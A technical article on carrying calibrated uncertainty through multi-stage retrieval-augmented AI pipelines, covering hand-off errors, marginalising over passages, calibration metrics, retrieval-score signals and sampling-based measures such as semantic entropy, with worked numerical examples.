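# Carrying Calibrated Uncertainty Through Multi-Stage AI Pipelines

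## Stages, hand-offs and what a confidence signal is

A multi-stage AI pipeline answers a question by passing work through a fixed sequence of components. In the most familiar design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents and a language model composes an answer from them. Many systems add a component that checks the draft and one that words the reply. Any stage can go wrong, and most produce a number related to how likely an error is, such as a search score, a token probability or the result of a check. Carrying calibrated uncertainty through the pipeline means turning those numbers into a probability that the final answer is right, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right.

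Most of the difficulty arises at the hand-offs, where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A confidence score that is accurate for the stage that produced it can still be misleading about the final answer if the hand-off drops a condition the score depends on.

### From question to answer

The pipeline used as an example from here on has four stages between the question and the user.

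| Stage | Takes in | Puts out | Evidence of reliability it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The question | Passages, in ranked order | A score for each passage |
| Generator | The question and the passages | A drafted answer | The probability of the answer's tokens (the word-pieces a language model produces one by one); agreement between repeated drafts |
| Verifier | The question, the draft and usually the passages | A judgement of the draft | A score, or a pass or fail |
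| Writer | The draft and whatever came with it | The text the user reads | The certainty of the wording |

Suppose the question asks for a year. The retriever finds two passages and gives passage A a 0.7 chance of being the one that settles the question and passage B a 0.3 chance. Given A, the generator answers "1987" with probability 0.95 and something else with probability 0.05. Given B, it answers "1991" with probability 0.9 and "1987" with probability 0.1.

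The simplest design keeps only the top passage. It drafts from A, gets "1987" and passes that on with a confidence of 0.95. This is a best-guess hand-off: the top-ranked passage travels to the next stage without its probability and without the alternative. A verifier that compares the draft with passage A will find it well supported, since A does support it, and the writer then produces a flat sentence with 1987 in it. No stage has made a mistake in arithmetic. But 0.95 is the probability of "1987" on condition that A is the right passage, and that condition holds only seven times in ten. Summing over both passages removes it:

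$$P(1987) = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.665 + 0.03 = 0.695$$

The probability of "1991" is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the remaining 0.035 covers any other answers the generator might draw from A. If a system reports 0.95 confidence on each of 1,000 questions like this one, about 695 of its answers will be right, rather than the expected 950.

The size of the error from a best-guess hand-off depends on what it discards. If B had also supported "1987", with probability 0.9, the sum would have been 0.935 and the reported 0.95 would have been nearly right. In other cases the answer itself changes. Suppose the retriever gives A 0.4 and two other passages 0.3 each, and both passages support the same answers with the same probabilities as B did in the original example. The best guess is still "1987" at 0.95, but the sum is only 0.44 for "1987" and 0.54 for "1991". The system therefore reports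 the less likely answer with near-certainty.

### Carrying the alternatives forward

Researchers in language processing faced this problem two decades ago. A typical pipeline ran a parser over a sentence and passed the single best parse to the next program, which added its own errors to the parser's. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, in which each stage's output is a random variable that depends on the outputs of earlier stages. Computing the exact distribution over the final output would mean summing over every possible intermediate output, and a sentence has far too many possible parses for that, so they used sampling. The first stage draws one output at random according to its probabilities, and each later stage draws one given the earlier outputs. After many passes, the most common final output is the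 estimate of the best one. They tested this on semantic role labelling (marking who did what to whom in a sentence) and textual entailment (deciding whether one text follows from another), and reported better performance than a pipeline that passes on only the single best output at each stage.

The sampling was meant to improve the final labels, but the same samples also yield a confidence. In the running example, a thousand passes would draw A about 700 times and B about 300 times, and about 695 of the passes would end in "1987", giving that answer a confidence of about 69.5%. A hundred passes would estimate this confidence with a standard error of four to five percentage points.

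Where the intermediate outputs are few, a system can compute the sum outright. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, did this over a handful of retrieved passages (five or ten in training). For a question *x*, passages *z* and an answer *y* made of *N* tokens, their RAG-Sequence model computes

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

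The product is the generator's probability for the whole answer given one passage, and the sum weights it by the retriever's probability for that passage. The retriever turns the question and the passage into vectors, and the weight is proportional to the exponential of their inner product. With two passages and the probabilities above, the formula reduces to the calculation that gave 0.695.

Lewis and colleagues used two ways to find the best answer under it. Both begin by searching for likely answers from each passage separately. "Thorough Decoding" then reruns the generator to fill in the missing probability whenever an answer found from one passage was not found from another. "Fast Decoding" skips those runs and treats the missing probabilities as zero. If the search from passage B returned only "1991", the fast version would omit the 0.03 and give "1987" a total of 0.665. The omission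 makes little difference here, but it could matter for an answer with weak support in many passages.

This sum is the probability that the model produces "1987". It is also a confidence, meaning the probability that 1987 is right, only if the retriever's and the generator's probabilities are both calibrated. Lewis and colleagues used the sum to train the system and to choose its answers. On question answering, they scored those answers by exact match with a reference, so a system could do well whatever probability it gave them.

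It also assumes that one of the retrieved passages settles the question. If there is a 0.2 chance that neither does, the other two probabilities shrink to 0.56 and 0.24, and the sum falls to 0.556. A generator can still answer correctly in this case from what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. At that rate, this case would add about 0.02 to the sum.

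A more practical obstacle is that many current systems never compute the separate terms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the system puts the retrieved documents into the model's prompt. If A and B go in together, the generator returns one probability for "1987", which already reflects some weighing of the two passages, though not the retriever's. Multiplying that probability by 0.7 would count the doubt about the passage twice, but leaving it unchanged may count the doubt too little. The paper's method, R²C, works on systems that alternate retrieval with reasoning. It accumulates uncertainty over the entire path and treats the retriever and the generator as distinct sources of uncertainty.

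### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is any measured quantity that a later stage or a user treats as evidence of how likely an output is to be right. This definition depends only on how the quantity is used, so it includes very poor signals. (*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* notes that papers sometimes write "uncertainty" when they mean an estimated confidence.) Whether a signal should be treated as evidence depends on two properties that vary independently.

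Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the condition that, among all predictions with confidence *p*, the share of correct ones is *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1; a hundred predictions at 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. No finite sample can test this at every value, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

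$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct predictions in bin *B<sub>m</sub>* and conf their average confidence.

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right outputs above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

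The Brier score responds to both. For *n* answers with confidence *f<sub>i</sub>*, and an outcome *d<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - d_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts, and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. It has that property: if the true chance is *q*, the expected score is lowest at *f* = *q*. His version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. On ten actual forecasts it came to 0.19, where a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 30% every time, the rate at which it did rain, would have scored 0.42.

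A signal can do well on one of the two properties and badly on the other, as the following example shows. It compares three signals on ten answers, six right and four wrong. ECE is calculated with ten equal-width bins.

| Signal | Value for right answers | Value for wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, inflated values | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
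| Same value for every answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Good ranking, values corrected | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The inflated signal separates right from wrong without a single error, yet a user who took its 0.85 literally would accept four wrong answers. The constant signal is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one answer from another. It even has the better Brier score. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews a way of splitting the score that explains this:

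$$\text{Brier} = \bar{d}(1-\bar{d}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j n_j (f_j - \bar{d}_j)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j n_j (\bar{d}_j - \bar{d})^2$$

The index *j* runs over the distinct values the signal takes, *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of answers with value *f<sub>j</sub>*, *d̄<sub>j</sub>* is the share of those that are right, and *d̄* is the share right overall. The first term depends only on how often the answers are right. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, and the third is the credit for telling cases apart. For the inflated signal they come to 0.24 + 0.29 − 0.24, so the penalty exceeds the credit. For the constant signal they come to 0.24 + 0 − 0. Yates calls a fault like the inflated signal's "mislabeling", because the forecaster discriminates perfectly but attaches the wrong numbers. This fault is the easier one to repair, since a rule learned from past cases that maps 0.95 to 1 and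 0.85 to 0 removes it entirely, whereas relabelling cannot improve the constant signal.

ECE should therefore not be used alone. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of models that predict the activity of compounds, makes the same criticism of calibration errors in general, that they measure calibration but not how well the predictions separate the cases. ECE also depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, all ten inflated values fall into one bin and the ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31, though the signal is the same. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, on a model that screens tissue images, therefore uses bins with equal numbers of cases and adds calibration measures that need no bins.

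Whether a confidence signal must be calibrated or only order cases usefully depends on its use. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) asked language models for a provisional answer with a stated confidence, and retrieved documents only when the confidence fell below a threshold chosen for each model on held-out data. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated and only modestly predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval (AUROC 0.628). It still worked well enough for routing. The scheme reached a mean F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, of 0.483, against 0.467 for retrieving every time, and it retrieved 20.4% fewer passages. A useful ordering is enough for a threshold tuned on past cases, but calibration is needed to report "70% likely" to a user or to compute the sum over passages, which multiplies the numbers together.

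A signal can lie between 0 and 1 without being a probability. *AB-RAG* (2026) computes a weighted sum of three signals from a RAG system and clips the result to that range so that it "can be read as a confidence". Clipping does not make answers scored 0.8 correct 80% of the time. One of the three signals is the average probability of the answer's tokens, which differs from the product used in RAG-Sequence. If five tokens each have probability 0.9, their average is 0.9, but their product, the probability of producing all five, is 0.59. Such a score may rank answers well, but turning it into a probability requires fitting it to recorded outcomes.

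### Four tasks

That further step is one of four tasks that discussions of AI confidence tend to conflate. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes them. Estimation produces a signal, and calibration corrects its size against observed outcomes. Communication puts the signal in a form that a person can interpret. Propagation is what happens to the signal as it passes to a new consumer, takes a new form or starts to serve a different decision.

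In the running example, the generator's 0.95 for "1987" given A is an estimate. Suppose that, on past questions, such answers were right only 90% of the time when the passage was the right one. Calibration then replaces 0.95 with 0.9, and the sum over passages becomes 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The best-guess hand-off, using the corrected figure, still reports 0.9. The user therefore gets a number that is 0.24 too high even though the generator is perfectly calibrated, because the remaining error comes from propagation. Even if the pipeline does compute 0.66, the writer may still produce "It was 1987", since such numbers are easily lost in prose. That would be a failure of communication, which better estimates upstream would not fix.

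Xia and colleagues argue that when propagation fails, the meaning of a signal often goes wrong before its numerical value does. They propose recording with each signal what it is about, what decision it serves, where in the system it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. This exposes a failure they call object drift, in which a later stage mistakes uncertainty about one thing for uncertainty about another. In the best-guess hand-off, for example, the 0.95 was confidence in the answer given passage A, but the user receives it as confidence in the answer itself. In a related failure, role mismatch, a system uses a quantity introduced for ranking or diagnosis to decide whether an answer goes out.

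Their example is an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor may have an exception for a laptop purchase under the travel budget policy, and the retrieved passages cover employees but say little about contractors. The system can respond to that gap by searching again. It can also warn the employee that policy coverage looks incomplete. The uncertainty is then about whether anyone has enough information to decide, rather than about the drafted answer, and a single confidence score on the draft would not convey that.

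The survey provides terms for describing confidence signals but no rules for combining them. Xia and colleagues list the missing theory among the open problems: no general result establishes when a signal stays calibrated after a system combines it with others across stages, and the standard results on averaging similar models do not carry over directly to a mixture of search scores, token probabilities and verifier judgements. The sum that gave 0.695 avoided this problem by treating every number in it as a calibrated probability with a stated condition. That assumption is most doubtful for the 0.7, because Lewis and colleagues' retriever derives its weights from inner products that measure how well a passage matches a question, and a passage can match closely without answering the question.

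## Retrieval scores as a confidence signal

In the running example, passage A came with a probability of 0.7. Most retrievers only produce scores for ranking passages, so a system that needs a probability has to derive one from those scores.

### How a retriever scores a passage

A dense retriever, such as the one in Lewis and colleagues' system, scores a passage by the inner product of two vectors, the embeddings of the question and the passage, or by their cosine, which is the inner product after scaling both to length one. BM25, an older method still in wide use, scores the words that the question and the passage share. For a question *q* and a passage *d* it computes

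$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\, \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\ell_d/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the passage, IDF is larger for rarer words, *ℓ<sub>d</sub>* is the passage's length, *ℓ̄* is the average passage length, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* are constants. A reranker is a model that reads the question and one passage together and outputs a single number. It is slow, so systems usually apply it only to the top results of a faster search.

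A BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and tends to grow with the number of words in the question. A score of 20 may therefore be a strong match for a short question and a weak one for a long question. With dense retrievers the trouble comes from training. Developers typically use a contrastive loss, which compares the score of a relevant passage *d*<sup>+</sup> with the scores of irrelevant passages *d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup>:

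$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,d_j^-)}}$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same question. Adding 0.3 to every score for a question multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. Training with this loss therefore doesn't make a score of 0.8 mean the same thing for two different questions. A reranker trained to predict yes-or-no relevance labels is an exception because its output is an estimated probability, though only for questions and labels like those in training.

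Like the loss, the passage weights in the RAG-Sequence sum depend only on the differences between inner products. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to a difference of 0.85 between two inner products, whether both are high or both are low. The weights add up to one even if both passages are useless.

### On topic, sufficient, right

A reader might take a high retrieval score to mean that the passage is on topic, that the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, or that the final answer is right. For example, a history of a town's first bridge will probably score well for a question about when the second bridge opened, even if it never gives that date.

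Relevance labels differ in which of the first two events they record. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026), a prompt asks language models to grade passages on a four-point scale. The top grade requires the exact answer or all the key information needed for it. The next grade down admits a passage whose answer is incomplete, indirect or mixed with a lot of other material. A probability fitted to "one of the top two grades" is thus a probability of something weaker than sufficiency. (A separate judgement of sufficiency can also decide whether a system answers at all.)

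Even a sufficient passage does not guarantee a right answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured how many questions a model could answer on its own but got wrong once passages were added to the prompt. In models of up to three billion parameters, oracle passages (the right ones, supplied on purpose) caused as many of these losses as noisy ones, within statistical error. In a pilot with 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% correctly without retrieval and 12.0% with it. When the prompt allowed it to ignore unhelpful passages, it still answered only 12.5% correctly.

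The events are linked by a simple identity. If *S* is the event that the passages suffice,

$$P(\text{right}) = P(S)\,P(\text{right} \mid S) + \bigl(1-P(S)\bigr)\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{not } S)$$

A perfectly calibrated retrieval score would supply *P(S)*. The other two terms depend on the generator, and a system has to measure them separately.

### The shape of the score list

Many systems nevertheless treat the size of the score as confidence and discard passages that score below a fixed threshold. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) points to this design in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems. The paper's "mirage" is a high score for a passage that matches the question's general meaning but violates one of its conditions, such as a date.

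Their alternative comes from query performance prediction, a line of research on estimating whether a search has worked when no one has judged the results. They tested six signals that need only the top *k* scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> ≥ … ≥ *s<sub>k</sub>*, and so add almost no computation. The table gives the formulas, with values for two invented questions. The first question's scores are 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, and the second's are 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.82.

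| Signal | Formula | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | $s_1$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score gap | $s_1 - s_k$ | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Score spread (standard deviation) | $\sigma_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2}$, with $\mu$ the mean score | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Normalised spread (NQC) | $\sigma_k$ divided by the mean absolute score | 0.157 | 0.012 |
| Largest spread | the highest $\sigma_i$ for $i = 2, \dots, k$ | 0.115 | 0.010 |
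| Top score times spread (LSMV) | $s_1 \times \sigma_k$ | 0.087 | 0.009 |

The top score is the same for both questions. The other five differ by a factor of nine or more, because in the first question one passage stands apart from the rest. Holdcroft and colleagues argue that a passage that meets all of a question's conditions tends to stand out this way, whereas a failed search returns many near-misses with similar scores. The contrastive loss may provide another reason, since adding a constant to all of a question's scores changes the top score but not the gap or the spread.

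The test covered eleven retrievers: BM25, seven dense retrievers and three built for questions that need reasoning. The 28 datasets came from three benchmarks. BEIR (four datasets) mostly requires matching by meaning, TEMPO (twelve) adds conditions about time, and BRIGHT (twelve) requires logical or multi-step reasoning. A search counted as a success if the top *k* results included at least one relevant document. The next table gives AUROCs for predicting success at *k* = 25, averaged over the eleven retrievers, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

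| Benchmark | Top score | Score gap | Top score times spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR | 0.69 (0.583–0.754) | 0.75 (0.626–0.805) | 0.76 (0.650–0.810) |
| TEMPO | 0.58 (0.472–0.649) | 0.66 (0.526–0.709) | 0.67 (0.510–0.720) |
| BRIGHT | 0.55 (0.520–0.611) | 0.62 (0.605–0.653) | 0.62 (0.590–0.650) |

On BRIGHT the top score is close to useless for every retriever. The gap is better, but with an AUROC of 0.62 it still ranks a failed search above a successful one 38% of the time. Holdcroft and colleagues call the signals moderate. They put the gain from replacing the top score with one of the five alternatives at five to ten times the differences among those alternatives. BM25 is an exception on two benchmarks. On BEIR the gap did slightly worse than the top score (0.695 against 0.701), and on TEMPO only the normalised spread reached 0.60.

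The gap may fail when a corpus holds several good passages, since a fact reported in ten articles would give ten similar scores. Holdcroft and colleagues reply that BRIGHT and TEMPO have about as many relevant documents per question as BEIR, or more, and that the gap helps there too. This answers the objection for the benchmarks as a whole, but the gap could still fail on an individual question whose answer appears in many places. That could happen in a company's archive, which may hold many near-copies of the same document.

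Requiring at least one relevant document among 25 is also a lenient standard, especially when the generator reads fewer than 25. Holdcroft and colleagues therefore also tested whether the final answer was right. For each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions, the language model Qwen3.6-27B answered from the top five documents, and GPT-4o judged the answer against reference documents. They then ranked the questions by each signal and measured accuracy on the most confident ones. Across all questions, 63.5% of the answers were right. Among the most confident 10%, accuracy was 65.8% when ranked by the top score and 74.1% when ranked by the gap. The figures were 65.6% and 71.0% for the most confident 25%, and 64.5% and 68.8% for the most confident 50%.

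These are averages over retrievers, and one retriever has a large effect on them. (The paper reports eleven retrievers in this test, but its detailed results list fourteen, which matches its total of 19,376 question-retriever pairs.) For the retriever listed as Qwen2, accuracy was only 39.1% on the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, against 76.8% on the 10% with the largest gaps. Without Qwen2, the average accuracy when only 10% of questions are answered is 67.9% for the top score and 73.9% for the gap, against 63.3% with no abstention. The gap's advantage over the top score shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.0, and the top score improves on no abstention by 4.6 points. For one retriever, RaDeR, the top score did better than the gap, by 5.8 points. Each retriever's figure at 10% is based on only 138 questions, so it has a standard error of about four points.

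Across all thresholds, the gap predicted a right answer with an average AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.62 for predicting a successful search. The top score had an AUROC of 0.513. Some loss is expected because the generator can answer incorrectly with good documents and correctly without them. The score gap alone is therefore a weak basis for confidence in the final answer, though every search provides it.

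### From a score to a probability

Turning any of these signals into a probability takes past questions with a recorded outcome for one of the three events. The simplest method is a logistic fit, which assumes that

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses *a* and *b* to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Suppose the signal is the score gap and the fit gives *a* = 10 and *b* = −1. The first invented question, with a gap of 0.27, then gets a probability of 0.85, and the second, with a gap of 0.03, gets 0.33.

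Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of success never falls as the score rises. Suppose a developer sorts 400 past questions by score into four equal bands, and the success rates from the lowest band to the highest are 30%, 50%, 44% and 76%. Because the rate falls between the second and third bands, the method averages those two and assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.76. It can fit curves that the logistic formula cannot, but it needs more labelled questions.

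Neither method changes the ranking, apart from ties, as long as higher scores do go with more successes. A well-calibrated curve fitted to a top score with an AUROC of 0.52 would be almost flat, so every question would get roughly the overall success rate. Holdcroft and colleagues therefore deny that the mirage is a calibration problem that tuning could solve.

A good fit can also go wrong when the system meets new material. The mildest case is a change in how often the search succeeds. Suppose that it succeeded for 70% of the labelled questions, but that the corpus holds an answer to only 40% of the new ones. If the scores of successes and failures otherwise look as before, the odds for any given score shrink by the ratio of the two base rates. A fitted 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, becomes

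$$4 \times \frac{0.4/0.6}{0.7/0.3} \approx 1.14, \qquad p = \frac{1.14}{1 + 1.14} \approx 0.53$$

Re-estimating the success rate would fix this. A change in the type of question is worse, because the relation between score and success also changes. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, the top score from BGE, a dense retriever, had an AUROC of 0.749 on BEIR and 0.538 on BRIGHT. AUROC does not depend on the success rate, so re-estimating that rate cannot close the gap. A curve fitted on BEIR would still give high-scoring BRIGHT questions high probabilities, even though the score barely predicts success on them. A larger corpus can cause a similar problem, because it contains more near-misses, which raise the top score for questions that have no answer in the corpus. Replacing the retriever changes the score scale altogether.

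Holdcroft and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on held-out questions. They measured rankings and correlations rather than calibration error, so their results don't show how well a fitted gap stays calibrated from one corpus to the next. This is easy to check, since two hundred new questions with a stated probability of 0.8 are enough to estimate the true rate to within about three points (one standard error), and a fall to 0.53 would be obvious. Conformal filtering of passages, which chooses a score threshold to meet a stated guarantee, likewise needs labelled questions that resemble the new ones.

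### What retrieved text does to the generator's confidence

The passages a retriever selects also change the next signal in the pipeline, the generator's token probabilities. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on eight datasets converted to multiple choice, with subjects ranging from health claims to code. The main generator was Llama-3.1-8B. The study measured uncertainty by the average size of a prediction set, which is a set of answer options built to contain the right one about 90% of the time. A less certain generator needs larger sets.

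Good passages usually made the generator more accurate and more certain. With the simplest form of RAG, accuracy on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, rose from 45% to 70%, and the average set shrank from 2.59 options to 1.94. Nguyen and colleagues then added ten random, irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones on three datasets. The table gives accuracy and average set size for the same simple RAG system.

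| Dataset | No retrieval | Ten retrieved documents | Ten retrieved and ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX (completing code) | 88%, 1.66 | 86%, 1.69 | 85%, 1.64 |
| LCA (describing code changes) | 21%, 4.64 | 76%, 2.46 | 22%, 4.47 |
| DialFact (claims in dialogue) | 47%, 2.55 | 72%, 2.05 | 47%, 2.36 |

The noise erased the entire accuracy gain from retrieval on LCA and DialFact, even though the useful documents were still in the prompt. The prediction sets grew, so the generator's probabilities partly reflected the problem. On DialFact, however, the sets were still smaller than without retrieval, although accuracy was the same. Part of that difference may come from coverage, which was 90% with the noise and 93% without retrieval.

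The result on HealthVer, a dataset of medical claims, is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues divided its questions by whether the model could answer them without retrieval. With retrieval, accuracy was 88% on those it could answer and 27% on the rest. The average set sizes were 2.59 and 2.69, on questions with only three options, so the generator's uncertainty barely distinguished the two groups.

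*URAG* also includes REPLUG, which runs the generator once per passage and averages the results, weighting them by retrieval score as RAG-Sequence does. On CRAG, a set of general questions, REPLUG's accuracy matched the simple system's (67% against 68%), but its sets were larger, averaging 3.72 options against 2.29. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the larger sets to disagreement between passages. The weights probably contribute too. REPLUG's scores are cosines, which differ only slightly between passages. For ten passages with cosines spaced evenly from 0.85 down to 0.60, the formula gives weights from 0.113 down to 0.088. REPLUG therefore weights the passages almost equally.

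Set size does not measure overconfidence directly, because the procedure adjusts its threshold to the generator's probabilities until the sets reach the desired coverage. An older study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), measured calibration directly. It gave nine models four-option medical questions from MedMCQA, along with a passage explaining the right answer, that passage plus two irrelevant ones, or three irrelevant ones. It used adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but puts equal numbers of cases in each bin. With three irrelevant passages, this error rose from 5.6 percentage points to between 34 and 43 for the small model Phi-3.5, depending on where the passages were in the prompt, and from 4.0 to between 19 and 24 for Qwen2.5-72B.

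Ozaki and colleagues concluded that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, and that Phi and Qwen can tell whether a document is relevant. Their figures for Phi-3.5 do not fit these conclusions well. Without documents, the model's mean confidence was 0.57 and 52% of its answers were right. Adding three irrelevant passages after the question raised its mean confidence to 0.83 and lowered its accuracy to 39%. These means were calculated by weighting the model's average confidence on right and wrong answers by the share of each.

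The helpful passage also disturbed calibration, making Phi-3.5 overconfident and Qwen2.5-72B underconfident. By the same calculation, with the passage after the question, Phi-3.5 had a mean confidence of 0.96 at 88% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B had 0.84 at 93%. Current models may not show effects of the same size, and some of the results probably reflect the prompt format, since Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21% even when the prompt included the right explanation. But the Phi-3.5 case points to a problem for pipelines. A correction learned when retrieval works can leave the generator badly overconfident when retrieval fails, so the correction also needs some information about the search.

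### Scores in the generator's prompt

A pipeline can supply that information by printing a score beside each passage and letting the generator decide how much weight to give it. *SGIC* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests this as part of a method in which a model revises its answer over several rounds. The prompt contains the earlier answers, each with an uncertainty score, and the documents, each with a score of its own. To score the documents, the system has the model answer from each one separately and treats a low answer probability as a sign that the document is unhelpful.

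Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, to use such prompts and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from at least two of ten passages. Without document scores, 76.2% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The model's own document scores raised this to 77.2%. With relevance scores from an embedding model instead, the result was 75.4%, slightly worse than with no scores. The test had 7,405 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The drop could therefore be chance, but there is no sign that the retrieval scores helped.

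The figure reached 85.7% with artificial scores that were always correct. This gives an idea of how much accurate labels could help, but it overstates the value of document labels because the artificial scores also revealed whether the earlier answer was right. The full method improved GPT-4o from 73.7% to 76.5% without fine-tuning. That comparison changes the document scores, the earlier answers and the answer scores together, so it cannot show which of them GPT-4o used.

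A generator that uses numbers in its prompt will also use wrong ones. In another *URAG* experiment, the prompt listed the model's own earlier confidence in each option. For the simple RAG system, accuracy hardly changed on most datasets, though the average prediction set on CRAG grew from 2.29 options to 2.91. Nguyen and colleagues then swapped the highest confidence with a lower one and kept the documents the same. Accuracy fell from 67% to 61% on CRAG and from 39% to 29% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, but did not fall on SciFact. These numbers described answers rather than passages, but if generators treat passage scores in the same way, a retriever's inflated score would do more harm in the prompt than outside it, because it could change the answer as well as the confidence attached to it.

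## Disagreement between sampled answers

A generator that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same prompt. If nine out of ten samples give 1987, that answer seems more reliable than if the ten samples give six different years. Measuring this agreement requires only the text of the answers, so it works even when a model's provider does not release token probabilities. In a pipeline, what the agreement measures depends on which stages run again for each sample, and often only the generator does.

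### From samples to a score

The best-known version of the signal is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues then applied it to false statements by language models in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

The method first samples *N* answers, typically five or ten, with the model picking each token at random according to its probabilities. It then groups the answers by meaning. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, compares them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other. The share of samples in a cluster *C<sub>k</sub>* estimates the probability that the model gives an answer with that meaning, and the entropy of the shares is the score:

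$$H = -\sum_{k} \frac{|C_k|}{N} \log \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

Suppose the five samples are "1987", "1987", "In 1987", "It was 1987" and "1991". Treated as strings, they have an entropy of 1.92 bits, mostly from differences in wording. Grouping them by meaning leaves two clusters, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. This entropy would be zero if all five samples agreed and 2.32 bits if each gave a different year.

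Self-consistency is simpler. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled several chains of reasoning and kept the most common answer. As a confidence signal, it is the share of *B* samples *r<sup>b</sup>* that match the answer *r* the system gives:

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[r^b \equiv r]$$

Entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, whereas self-consistency is the share of them that match one particular answer. If the system in the example answered "1991", the entropy would still be 0.72 bits but the self-consistency would be 0.2. Both measures are coarse with few samples. For example, if the model's true probability for an answer is 0.7, the share among five samples has a standard error of about 0.2.

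Published semantic entropies are not all on one scale. The formula above counts samples. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use a version with token probabilities:

$$SE = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log \tilde{P}(c_i)$$

Here *P̃(c<sub>i</sub>)* is the sum of the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in cluster *c<sub>i</sub>*, and the formula gives every cluster equal weight. With ten samples, the counting version cannot exceed 2.3 (in natural logarithms), while the averages in their main comparison lie between 3 and 6. The grouping rule also varies. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, groups two answers if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "Paris" and "a city in France" would form one cluster instead of two. Because of these differences, a threshold tuned on one version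 can't be used for another.

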